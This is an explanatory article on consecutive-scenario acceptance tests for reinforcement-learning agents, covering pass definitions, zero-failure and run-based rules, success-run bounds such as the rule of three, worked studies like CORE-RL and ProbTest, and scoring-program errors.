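# Consecutive-scenario tests for reinforcement-learning agents: what counts as a pass and how many scenarios are enough

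## What is a consecutive-scenario test?

A consecutive-scenario test checks whether a trained AI agent behaves safely across many different situations. Testers run the agent through a series of randomised environments, record a pass or a fail for each, and accept the agent only if it stays safe in all of them. They don't need access to the agent's inner workings, which is often unavailable. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes vendors who protect their intellectual property by delivering learned controllers, including some for mobile-phone networks, as sealed programs or remote services, so the buyer can only observe what the controller does.

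"Consecutive-scenario test" is a descriptive term, and no standard protocol has that name. The nearest established procedures come from reliability engineering. Hahn and Gage, of General Electric, worked out the statistics of a procedure that accepts a piece of equipment after a set number of consecutive successful start-ups. Gera, in *The TSCSTFCF Procedure for Reliability Demonstration*, mentions lawn mowers, batteries and power generators as typical subjects. In *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, the British Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems uses "plan" to mean the pass/fail criteria of a statistical test, whose parameters the customer and the supplier agree on. Much of this carries over to AI agents, but a learned controller meets a different scene each time, while a generator's cold starts are much alike. The controller's maker may also have trained it on scenes very similar to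 those in the test.

### The agent and its task

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), a paper on a widely used toolkit of practice environments, describes the usual set-up. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Training changes the agent to increase its total reward. The agent's experience is divided into episodes, each starting from a randomly drawn initial state and running until the environment reaches an end state.

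Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write the policy as π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The agent can therefore act differently on two visits to the same state.

One example is a simulated robot from Safety Gym, a set of environments that Ray, Achiam and Amodei built for research on safe agents in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The robot moves on a flat floor, with one motor for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. It must reach a goal without entering any hazard. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive straight across.

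According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, which documents the current version, the first level with hazards has eight of them, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The program draws the positions of the robot and the objects uniformly at random from a square three units wide, and their rotations from the full circle. The robot senses its surroundings through simulated lidar, with 16 readings for the goal and 16 for the hazards. The reward at each step is a constant times the distance the robot has moved closer to the goal, and it is negative when the robot moves away. When the robot reaches the goal, it receives a bonus and a new goal appears elsewhere on the same floor.

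That reward does not depend on the hazards. Safety Gym tracks them with a separate number, the cost, which by default is 1 for every step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. A robot that spends twelve steps crossing a hazard ends the episode with a cost of 12, and quite possibly with more reward than a robot that went around it.

If the cost is simply subtracted from the reward, an agent may still do best by behaving unsafely. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announcement gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay is high enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a separate cost, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets that rate. A separate cost also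 lets testers see what the agent did wrong apart from what it did well.

### Why the training environment is a poor test

If the eight hazards had stayed in the same places throughout training, the robot could have memorised one path and achieved a perfect test result on the same floor without learning to avoid hazards. Ray and colleagues therefore randomise the layout at the start of every episode, although they do not reserve separate layouts for testing.

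Agents can memorise a surprisingly large number of training levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level from a number. Eight agents trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth met a new level in almost every episode. All of them then played unseen levels from the same generator, with no further learning. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did substantially worse on the unseen levels than on the training levels, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out the framing that has since become standard, in which an agent trains on one set of environments and is tested on another, and the gap between the two scores measures how well its policy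 generalises.

Agents can overfit to the physics of their training environment as well as its layout. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots under a single physics setting, then tested them under 100 unseen settings, in which two quantities such as mass, friction or gravity were scaled to between 0.1 and 3 times the default. When balancing an inverted pendulum, these agents averaged 527 points, compared with 907 for agents trained on 26 different settings. For a one-legged hopping robot, the averages were 622 and 1,260. The averages differed in the same direction for the study's two more complex robots, but results varied so much across the five repeat training runs that the ranges overlapped.

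GS and colleagues point out that policies trained in idealised simulators often fail when exposed to sensor noise and actuator friction, so their procedure adds random errors to both the policy's observations and its actions. The starting state also matters, because a robot that is safe when it starts from one corner of the floor may hit a hazard when it starts from another.

Testers who randomise layout, physics, noise and starting state can still miss something they held fixed without noticing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists map layouts, traffic patterns and simulator bugs among the things an agent can overfit to. For network controllers, it recommends holding out whole kinds of scenario, such as link failures and high-load days, as well as random seeds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, gives the example of a robot tested in one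 kitchen. However many new episodes the robot completes in that kitchen, with the same objects and camera position, they are not reliable evidence of how it will perform in another kitchen.

### The parts of the test

Five things define a consecutive-scenario test, and a result means little until the tester has stated all of them.

The test requires a frozen policy, meaning one that no longer learns, but it is common to evaluate policies that are still learning. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) audited the code of twelve projects that use ProcGen, a collection of procedurally generated games. Eleven of them evaluate agents on unseen levels, and six of those eleven report a running average collected during training, which mixes results from several versions of the policy.

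Besides fixing the weights, the tester must fix how the policy turns its probabilities into an action. In the game Miner, Keshari's agents averaged 5.93 on unseen levels when they drew each action at random according to the learned probabilities. With the same weights, they scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which is worse than the 1.17 that purely random play achieved. A pass therefore applies only to the combination of weights and action rule that was tested. *Physical AI* also calls for a protocol to specify whether the agent may update its memory or its parameters during the test, since a robot that carries its notes from one scenario to the next is a different agent in the fiftieth scenario than in the first.

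The scenario distribution is the probability distribution from which the tester draws test environments. For the robot, this is the program that places the hazards and the goal, sets the friction and sensor noise, and picks the starting position. A scenario is one draw from this distribution, run for one episode, and it is held-out if the agent did not encounter it in training. GS and colleagues reset the simulator to an independently drawn state before every episode, so that nothing carries over from the last one.

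The tester then marks each scenario as a pass or a fail. In the simplest version, the robot passes if its cost is still zero after 1,000 steps. The tester also decides before the test begins how many passes to require, because a longer run without failures rules out lower failure rates. Finally, the test needs a rule for what happens after a failure.

Most research evaluations leave out these last two parts. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a good example of careful current practice, draws 1,000 grid layouts at random, runs the trained policy once on each, and reports the share that the policy solved. That share estimates how often the policy succeeds, but the test has no rule for accepting or rejecting the policy, so it leaves open whether a solve rate of 99 per cent, or ten failures in 1,000, would be acceptable.

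### Three rules for counting successes

People describe at least three different rules in nearly the same words, and the same agent can pass under one rule and fail under another. For example, the robot might stay clear of the hazards in 98 out of 100 scenarios but spend 30 steps inside a hazard in each of the other two, scenarios 12 and 47.

| Rule | Condition for acceptance | Outcome for this robot |
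|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure test | Passes in all of the first 50 scenarios | Rejected at scenario 12 |
| Open-ended run test | 50 passes in a row, anywhere in the series | Accepted at scenario 97 |
| Average over consecutive episodes | Mean cost of at most 1 over 100 scenarios | Accepted, with a mean of 0.6 |

A zero-failure test applies "safe in every one" strictly. The tester fixes the number of scenarios, *n*, in advance and rejects the agent if it fails any of them.

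An open-ended run test continues through failures until the agent completes a run (an unbroken series of passed scenarios) of the required length *m*. The robot in the table fails twice, which resets the count to zero each time, then passes scenarios 48 to 97 to complete the required run of 50. A failure only lengthens the test. The equipment procedure that Hahn and Gage analysed works this way. The weakness is that an agent with any steady chance of passing each scenario will eventually pass 50 in a row if the tester keeps going.

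An average-based test compares the mean score over a block of episodes with a threshold, without passing or failing each episode, so good episodes can make up for bad ones. Safe reinforcement learning mostly uses averages. Ray and colleagues require the expected cost of an episode to stay below a limit, and Ji and colleagues define an acceptable policy in much the same way. An agent can meet such a limit while driving through hazards in some of its episodes, provided the others have low enough costs.

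### The "solved" criterion in OpenAI Gym

The best-known use of "consecutive" in reinforcement learning is in an averaging rule for CartPole, a beginner's task in OpenAI Gym. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole standing on it from falling. The Gym wiki's *CartPole v0* page defines the task as solved when the average reward is at least 195 over 100 consecutive trials. Some of those trials can score below 195, although the rule is easy to misread as requiring 100 successes in a row.

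The arithmetic contradicts that reading. According to the *Cart Pole* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, the agent earns one point per step, and this version of the task stops at 200 steps. A perfect record over 100 trials is 20,000 points, and the criterion requires 19,500. An agent can drop the pole at step 10 in two trials, losing 190 points each time, and still average 196.2. A third such fall lowers the average to 194.3, below the threshold. An agent that drops the pole at step 195 in every trial averages exactly 195, so it solves the task even though it never keeps the pole up to the end.

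The later version of CartPole limits each trial to 500 steps and sets the passing threshold at an average of 475 steps over a hundred trials. An agent can therefore pass even if the pole falls at step 10 in at most five trials, provided it stays up for all 500 steps in the others.

The criterion also does not require a frozen policy. The OpenAI Gym wiki's *Leaderboard* gives similar thresholds for other tasks, 200 for landing a simulated spacecraft and 900 for a car-racing game. For many of them it also lists how many episodes each entrant needed "before solve", which measures learning speed. Brockman and colleagues had proposed it for that purpose, with thresholds they chose ad hoc for each environment, and they noted that Gym had no hidden test set. The hundred trials could also come at any point in a longer series, so earlier failures did not count, much as in an open-ended run test.

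A score can hide failures. For example, one car-racing agent on the leaderboard averaged 901, just above the passing threshold. According to a footnote, its developers had given back some of the points it lost when it died, to help with training, and had left this adjustment on during the evaluation. When the agent was retested without it, it scored 820.

Gymnasium still lets developers register a reward threshold for each environment, which the Farama Foundation's *Register and Make* page describes as the level at which an agent counts as having learnt it. An average is a reasonable way to judge that. To turn CartPole into a zero-failure test, a tester would have to freeze the policy, count any fall before step 200 as a failure, and reject the agent at the first failure. The agent that always drops the pole at step 195 would fail on its first trial.

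## What must an agent do to pass a scenario?

Before counting passes, a tester has to write down a definition of a pass, because two people can watch the same recording of the robot among its hazards and reach different verdicts. They may disagree about whether the robot can briefly clip a hazard's edge, or whether it must reach its goal as well as do no harm. GS and colleagues tested twelve agents with CORE-RL, their procedure for sealed controllers, and reported that nine meet the acceptance threshold if a pass means completing the task, five if it means staying safe, and two if it means both.

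### How much unsafe behaviour is too much?

Under the strictest rule, an agent fails at its first unsafe step, so it passes only with a cost of zero. This rule suits irreversible harm, such as running into a person, but it suits other kinds of cost less well. In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes, an agent incurs cost for touching or displacing hazards, leaving a safe region and, in some tasks, exceeding a speed limit. Many testers would rather not fail a robot that goes slightly over the speed limit for one step in 1,000.

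The usual alternative is to set a budget, *d*, and fail the agent if its total cost over the episode exceeds *d*. This is stricter than limiting the average cost across episodes to *d*. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a limit on the average does not hold each episode to the budget.

Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the choice is partly arbitrary. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, takes its thresholds from outside references and does not adjust them for each object or task. Its violation rates therefore depend on the thresholds chosen, although moderate changes to them leave the ranking of the agents largely the same. That stability is reassuring for ranking agents, but much less so for an acceptance test, which compares one agent with a fixed standard.

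Some dangers depend on the order of events. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, set 200 household tasks for a simulated robot arm, and in some of them the arm has to close a jar before lifting it. A program checks the rule at every step, and once the arm has broken it, the violation stands whatever the arm does later in the episode. The rule only forbids lifting the jar before it is closed, so an arm that never touches the jar obeys it, though that arm would fail a rule that also required closing the jar at some point. Peng and colleagues use the weaker rule because a program can then identify the exact step at which the arm breaks it. They also ignore violations that exist before the arm first touches a task object, so a cup that fell over while the simulator was setting up the scene would not count against the arm.

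The tester must also decide when to stop watching. In *SafeStage* (2026), a test of four robot-control models, the robots often left objects in unstable positions. A tester who gives a verdict as soon as an object reaches its target could miss a later fall.

### Must the agent also complete its task?

If a scenario is judged only on safety, a robot that starts clear of every hazard and never moves will always pass. Judging only task completion lets an agent pass even if it completes the task unsafely. In the *SafeStage* tests, 23.9 per cent of all episodes ended with the task complete and the safety requirement broken. *SafeVLA-Bench* includes a small trial on a physical arm, in which 4 of the 26 successful episodes were unsafe.

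Testers can close both loopholes by requiring the agent to reach its goal and obey every constraint in the same episode. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts only episodes that meet both conditions. The paper's reason is that nobody can say in general how much constraint violation a little more reward justifies, and a joint count avoids having to decide.

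Under a joint verdict, a robot that runs out of time, falls over or stands still fails the scenario because it has missed its goal, even if it committed no violations. GS and colleagues adopt a joint verdict partly because an agent could otherwise avoid all violations by ending every episode immediately.

The drawback is that a robot that halts in front of a blocked corridor gets the same verdict as one that drives into a person. If a human operator can take over, halting may be what the buyer wants. But some unfinished episodes do involve unsafe behavior. In *SafeManip* (2026), another benchmark for robot arms, agents broke the safety rules about 1.7 to 7 times as often per safety-relevant situation in failed episodes as in successful ones. A tester can distinguish safe failures from unsafe ones by recording task success and safety separately for every scenario, and can state in advance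 which combination counts as a pass.

### CORE-RL, a worked acceptance test

GS and colleagues trained 12 agents, one for each combination of four algorithms and three Safety-Gymnasium environments. SafetyPointGoal is the floor with eight hazards, SafetyCar puts a car-like robot on the same kind of floor, and SafetyAnt has a four-legged robot run under a speed limit. PPO and TRPO maximize only reward, while their variants, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, also apply an adjustable penalty for cost.

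An episode counts as a failure if the agent misses its goal or if its total cost exceeds the budget, which is 100 in the main results. Each agent runs for 10,000 episodes. The tester then uses the number of failures to calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the agent's failure probability at 90 per cent confidence. The agent passes if this bound is no higher than the target failure rate of 5 per cent. Unlike a zero-failure test, this procedure allows some failures.

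GS and colleagues issue decisions only on the joint verdict, but they publish the figures for task and safety separately as well. Applying the same 5 per cent threshold to each gives these counts:

| What counts as a pass | SafetyAnt | SafetyCar | SafetyPointGoal | Agents accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 |
| Keeps cost within 100 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 12 |
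| Does both | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 12 |

On SafetyAnt, PPO-Lagrangian fails the task in only 1.6 per cent of episodes, but it fails 80.9 per cent when the speed limit also counts. The only agent that passes on SafetyAnt was trained with TRPO-Lagrangian. It fails 0.8 per cent of episodes, and never by going over budget.

The TRPO-Lagrangian agent on SafetyCar is a closer case. It fails the task in 1.6 per cent of episodes and exceeds the budget in 3.0 per cent, and it would pass on either count alone. The two failures almost never occur in the same episode, so the combined rate is 4.6 per cent. That is below the 5 per cent target, but the upper bound on the rate is 5.1 per cent, so the procedure rejects the agent.

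This agent fails only because of a statistical correction, without which its bound would be about 4.9 per cent. GS and colleagues test each agent under nine combinations of noise, and the more bounds a tester calculates, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. They therefore divide the permitted 10 per cent chance of error among the nine bounds, a step known as a Bonferroni correction, which raises every bound. The correction is sound if the buyer wants all nine bounds to hold at once. But it means that the result for a car driving in ideal conditions depends partly on how many other conditions the tester chose to try.

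### The same agents with noise

The nine combinations pair three strengths of sensor noise with the same three strengths of action noise (0, 0.05 and 0.1), scaled to the range of each reading or action. GS and colleagues use the results to map the agent's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it still meets the target.

The TRPO-Lagrangian agent that passes SafetyPointGoal is affected much more by sensor noise than by action noise. It fails 2.9 per cent of episodes without noise and 3.0 per cent with the strongest Gaussian (bell-curve) noise on its actions alone. Sensor noise of 0.05 alone raises the failure rate to 39 per cent, and the strongest noise on both raises it to 68 per cent. The certificate therefore covers a robot with imprecise motors only if its sensors are near-perfect. The same agent passes all nine settings of a bounded disturbance that the study calls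 adversarial, with strengths of up to 0.06, so that label does not reliably show how hard a test is.

Near the threshold, small chance differences can change whether an agent passes. The SafetyCar agent that fails without noise passes when Gaussian noise of either strength disturbs its actions. It failed 460 episodes without noise, and 444 and 435 with it. Differences of that size easily arise by chance among 10,000 episodes, so these results don't show that noise improves the agent's driving.

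The study's account of delayed actions is inconsistent. The main text calls the same SafetyCar agent unreliable when its actions take effect late, but in the detailed results it passes in seven of the twelve delay settings, including all three with the longest delay, and fails in all three with no delay. The longest delay also reduced its average reward from 23.4 to 18.6, so the agent may have met fewer hazards because it covered less ground. Failure rates were far higher when the floor layout changed, at 18.9 per cent on the "mild" layouts and 15.8 per cent on the "hard" ones.

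### What the CORE-RL results leave open

GS and colleagues trained each algorithm once per environment, with one random seed. They therefore certified particular policies, which is what a buyer needs, but their results cannot show that TRPO-Lagrangian generally produces safer agents than PPO-Lagrangian. Results can vary widely between seeds. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained ten PPO-Lagrangian agents on the same simulated driving task, changing only the seed. The best agent exceeded a cost of 100 in 14 per cent of test episodes, and the worst did so in 60 per cent.

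The cost limit is also loose. The Lagrangian algorithms were trained to a target average cost of 25, but the test allows up to 100 in every episode. At a cost of 1 per unsafe step, the floor robot can spend 100 of its 1,000 steps in a hazard and still pass. Tetteh and Fleming classify any episode with a cost above 100 as a catastrophe.

GS and colleagues also recalculated the bounds under other budgets. The nine adversarial settings hardly affect the SafetyPointGoal robot. For the agent that passes with this robot, the average bound across those settings is 3.3 per cent with a budget of 100, 20 per cent with a budget of 50 and 48 per cent with a budget of 25. At a failure rate of 48 per cent, the agent would pass ten scenarios in a row less than once in 600 attempts. It would pass even less often if any violation counted as a failure.

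The study also calculates a lower bound on each agent's average reward, but in two of the three environments the bound is too loose to be useful. The SafetyPointGoal agent averages 21.7 points without noise, with a lower bound of −278. Under the strongest noise, when it fails two-thirds of its episodes, the bound is −299. The study uses Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts a margin proportional to the full range of possible episode rewards. The published figures imply a range of about 20,000 points, far more than this robot earns. The same margin matters less on SafetyAnt, where the agent that passes averages 2,863 points and has a lower bound of 2,563.

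### Safety by inaction

The SafetyAnt results include an extreme example of an agent that appears safe because it can no longer do its job. Without noise, the PPO agent exceeds its cost budget in 97.5 per cent of episodes. With sensor noise of 0.05, it stays within budget in all 10,000 episodes, but its task failures rise from 16 to 86 per cent. The noise leaves the robot unable to run, so it doesn't break the speed limit and would get a perfect score on a test that measured only safety.

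Peng and colleagues measured the effect in robot arms by testing three general-purpose robot-control models on the household tasks without further training. The models appeared safe in 78 to 83 per cent of episodes but completed fewer than 2 per cent of the tasks. In half to four-fifths of the apparently safe episodes, the arm never touched a task object. When it did touch one, it broke a safety rule 30 to 54 per cent of the time.

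To separate caution from inactivity, Peng and colleagues split the violation rate into two factors:

violation rate = share of episodes in which the arm engages × violation rate when it engages

For a model called π0.5, the overall violation rate was about 0.41 × 0.54 = 0.22 before further training and 0.84 × 0.21 = 0.18 afterwards. The model acted twice as often and still broke the rules less. Training also made an older model, π0, safer when it acted, but it acted so much more often that its overall violation rate rose from 16.7 to 23.8 per cent. On a test that counted only violations, π0 would therefore have scored better before the further training.

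Inaction can also make a new training method look better than it is. Tetteh and Fleming added a bonus to the reward of PPO-Lagrangian agents in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The bonus depends on how well an image of the road matches written descriptions of good driving, as judged by an image-and-text model. In the densest traffic, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent. However, 28.6 per cent of episodes from agents trained with the bonus combined zero cost with very little reward, compared with 5.2 per cent from those trained without it. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that passive driving may explain part of the improvement, and note that the zero-cost, low-reward episodes came mostly from two of the ten training runs.

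Leaving out the zero-cost, low-reward episodes from both groups gives catastrophe rates of about 27 per cent for the new agents and 33 per cent for the ordinary ones, which shrinks the gap from 12 percentage points to 6. This calculation is rough because low reward is an imperfect sign of passivity, but it suggests that better driving may not account for the whole improvement.

In a simulated motor race from the same study, cost was almost useless as a measure of safety. No agent completed any of the course's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes. Average cost and distance driven had a correlation of 0.98 across six groups of agents, so ranking the agents by cost would mostly rank them by how little they moved. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) gives a similar example from Safety-Gymnasium's CarPush task. A training method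 called VICRL had a cost of 56, compared with 245 for an agent trained without regard to cost, but VICRL's reward was below zero and it effectively failed the task.

Requiring task success removes the incentive to do nothing. The alternative is to judge safety only in episodes where the agent engages, as Peng and colleagues do in one of their two main measures. That works well for comparing models, but a consecutive-scenario test would also need a rule for scenarios where the agent doesn't engage. Discarding them would let an agent skip the hard ones and build an unbroken run of passes from the rest.

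### When the scoring program is wrong

A program normally decides whether an agent passes, and an error in it can reward or punish the wrong agents. Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, found such an error in VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks robot-control models by success and by safety cost. One of the program's rules adds 10 to the cost if it detects a fallen object at the end of an episode.

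The released version checked whether an object had dropped by comparing its position with a stored starting position, and the stored positions were often wrong. For stationary obstacles they were about 7 centimetres too high, so an object resting normally on the table appeared to have dropped. The program also ran this check only when the robot had completed its task, so a robot that ran out of time was not penalised for dropped objects.

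Jiang exposed the fault by applying the fall check to scenes where the robot never moved. The released version reported a fall in all 1,950 checks of stationary obstacles and in 1,352 of 1,560 checks of teapots. A revised version, which the developers had labelled a minor bug fix, reported no falls in 5,720 checks across all object types.

The revision reversed the order of two models. Jiang scored the same recorded episodes with both versions, on tasks with moving obstacles:

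| Model | Tasks completed | Average cost, released version | Average cost, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 89% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| SmolVLA | 36% | 3.9 | 15.3 |

In the released version, π0 looked more dangerous than SmolVLA mainly because it succeeded more often and so incurred the false penalty more often. When Jiang removed the fall penalty, the difference between the two models almost disappeared. Jiang does not accept the revised ranking as a measure of safety either. Nearly all of the new gap comes from failed episodes, in which SmolVLA's gripper made more contact with obstacles, and nobody has checked whether either version's costs agree with human judgements of safety.

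Of the 30 leaderboard entries, 26 have scores consistent with the faulty version, although the published averages cannot be used to prove which version produced them. The version installed by default still had the fault when Jiang checked in November 2026.

An error like this would be more damaging in a zero-failure test than in an average. On one set of tasks with stationary obstacles, all 56 successful episodes that Jiang recorded under the released version included a fall charge, so a test that required zero cost would have failed the robot in every one of them.

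Jiang recommends running a motionless robot through the scoring program whenever the code changes. This requires no trained agent or specialised hardware. Under a joint verdict, the robot should fail every scenario for missing its goal, but it should not fail any for causing harm unless something moves into it. Jiang also advises recording each rule's result in every episode, so that testers can correct old verdicts without running the robot again.

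## How much does an unbroken run of successes prove?

An unbroken run of passes can make high failure probabilities implausible, and a longer run makes lower ones implausible too, but no run can show that an agent never fails. An agent that passes 100 scenarios in a row might fail only once in a million scenarios on average, but it might also fail once in 50, since about 13 per cent of agents with that failure rate would pass all 100.

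### From a clean run to an upper bound

Let *p* be the agent's failure probability, the chance that it fails a scenario drawn from the scenario distribution. It then passes one scenario with probability 1 − p. If the tester draws the scenarios independently, these probabilities multiply, and the agent passes all *n* of them with probability

(1 − p)^n

Here *p* is the probability of failure averaged over scenarios. It is 2 per cent both for a robot that always fails on one layout in 50 and never on the rest, and for a robot with a 2 per cent chance of failing on any layout, so this test can't distinguish them.

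The tester next chooses a small probability δ, usually 5 per cent, and works out how bad an agent could be and still have that chance of passing. Solving (1 − p)^n = δ for *p* gives

upper bound on p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

After 100 consecutive passes, with δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.0 per cent. An agent that fails more often than that would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 100 scenarios. The confidence level is 1 − δ, or 95 per cent here. Engineers have long used the same calculation under the name "success run", and *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (Luko, 1997) reviews its theory.

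There is a shortcut for the 95 per cent level. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. With fewer cases it overstates the bound slightly:

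| Passes in a row | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% |

Ten passes in a row are very weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails one scenario in four would pass ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

To plan a test, the tester sets the bound equal to the target failure rate p* and solves for the number of scenarios, rounding up:

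n = ln δ / ln(1 − p*)

| Target failure rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes about 50 per cent more scenarios, whereas making the target ten times stricter takes ten times as many. The first entry applies to CORE-RL, where GS and colleagues calculate that 45 episodes without a failure would have been enough.

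### Two tests that use the formula

*ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) adds a zero-failure test to PyTest, a common tool for checking Python programs. The programmer sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the acceptable chance of missing a program that exceeds it. The tool then calculates the number of runs and stops at the first failure. The calculation is based on the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to see every item in a set. With only two items, pass and fail, the result is practically the same as that of the formula above.

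They tried the tool on two Gymnasium tasks, with agents trained by Q-learning, a basic method that keeps a table of how promising each action is in each position. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid with holes in it, on ice so slippery that it moves in its intended direction only a third of the time. They allowed the agent to fall into a hole in at most 1 per cent of runs, which takes 299 runs to test, and to exceed a step limit in at most 0.1 per cent, which takes 2,995. In Cliff Walking, they allowed the agent to fall off a cliff in at most 0.1 per cent of runs.

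To see how often the test gave the right answer, Christensen and colleagues estimated each agent's failure rate from 100,000 runs and then repeated the whole test 100 times. These are some of the results:

| Agent and type of failure | Limit | Runs per test | Estimated failure rate | Tests that found a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lake, 20 training episodes, holes | 1% | 299 | 11.9% | 100 of 100 |
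| Small lake, 30 training episodes, holes | 1% | 299 | 1.6% | 100 of 100 |
| Large lake, 15,000 training episodes, holes | 1% | 299 | 1.2% | 99 of 100 |
| Large lake, 25,000 training episodes, holes | 1% | 299 | 0.0% | 0 of 100 |
| Large lake, 25,000 training episodes, step limit | 0.1% | 2,995 | 6.0% | 100 of 100 |
| Small lake, 100 training episodes, step limit | 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.2% | 99 of 100 |
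| Cliff, 25,000 training episodes | 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.7% | 100 of 100 |

The test caught even the agents that were only slightly over the limit, as the formula predicts. Early in training, the Frozen Lake agents got better at one requirement while getting worse at the other. After 10 training episodes on the small lake, agents fell into a hole in 53 per cent of runs and exceeded the step limit in 1.1 per cent. After 30 episodes, they fell in only 1.6 per cent of runs but exceeded the step limit in 71.5 per cent, because they had learned to avoid the holes before they had learned to get across. All these figures apply to fixed maps, on which only the slipping varied from run to run, so a pass doesn't show that an agent would also pass on a lake with its holes elsewhere.

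Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, use a zero-failure test to decide which learned controllers may run on real hardware. Their controllers balance a pole on a cart or fly a four-rotor drone, and each scenario combines a random starting state with random disturbances. They set both the target failure rate and δ at 1 per cent, so the formula requires 459 scenarios without a failure.

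Four controllers trained by versions of a standard reinforcement-learning method failed on both the cart and the drone, although they had all reached similar total rewards in training. On the standard range of starting states, they broke a safety constraint in 2.6 to 13.7 per cent of cart scenarios and 5.3 to 47.6 per cent of drone scenarios. Even the best of them would pass 459 scenarios in a row only about once in 140,000 attempts. The controllers that passed had trained on a set of scenarios that was repeatedly expanded to include the ones they failed. They later worked on the physical cart and drone, including in wind from a high-power fan.

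### What does 95 per cent confidence mean?

At 95 per cent confidence, an agent right at the limit would have a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. The chance that an agent which has passed is over the limit is a different quantity, so Christensen and colleagues make a natural mistake when they write that, if all the runs pass, the property holds with probability 1 − ε (ε is their symbol for δ).

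Even at 95 per cent confidence, every agent that passes a test may be worse than the target. Suppose a developer submits 1,000 agents, each of which fails 2 per cent of scenarios, to a 299-scenario test with a target of 1 per cent. Two or three of them will probably pass. Each will receive a certificate stating, with 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate is at most 1 per cent, and all of these certificates will be wrong. The test has still worked as designed, because it rejected all the other agents.

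Every agent with a clean run of 299 scenarios gets the same upper bound on its failure rate. For any one agent, the bound from a clean run is therefore either right every time or wrong every time. The 95 per cent describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many repetitions of the test, including those in which the agent fails some scenarios and gets a higher bound. An agent whose failure rate is above the clean-run bound seldom has a clean run, so the method seldom gives it a bound that is too low.

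A confidence level means little without a failure rate, so a report that an agent is "safe with 99 per cent confidence" is incomplete unless it also states how often the agent may fail. After 299 consecutive passes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.77 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, 1.0 per cent at 95 and 1.5 per cent at 99.

### Will the next run be clean too?

Most buyers would rather know the probability that the agent will fail in future. To calculate that, the tester needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of *p* was before the test. Bayes' rule then updates the prior with the results.

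The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* passes, the probability density of each value of *p* is proportional to (1 − p)^n. An agent with failure probability *p* passes *m* further scenarios with probability (1 − p)^m, and averaging this over the updated density gives

chance that the next m scenarios are all clean = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

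*Bayesian Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration* (Rahrouh, 2005) derives a general version of this formula for other priors. After 100 passes, the uniform prior gives a 99 per cent chance of passing the next scenario, 91 per cent for all of the next ten, and 9 per cent for all of the next thousand. With that prior, the chance of passing another n scenarios after n passes is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is always more than one half, so a robot that has passed 100 scenarios has about an even chance of passing another 100.

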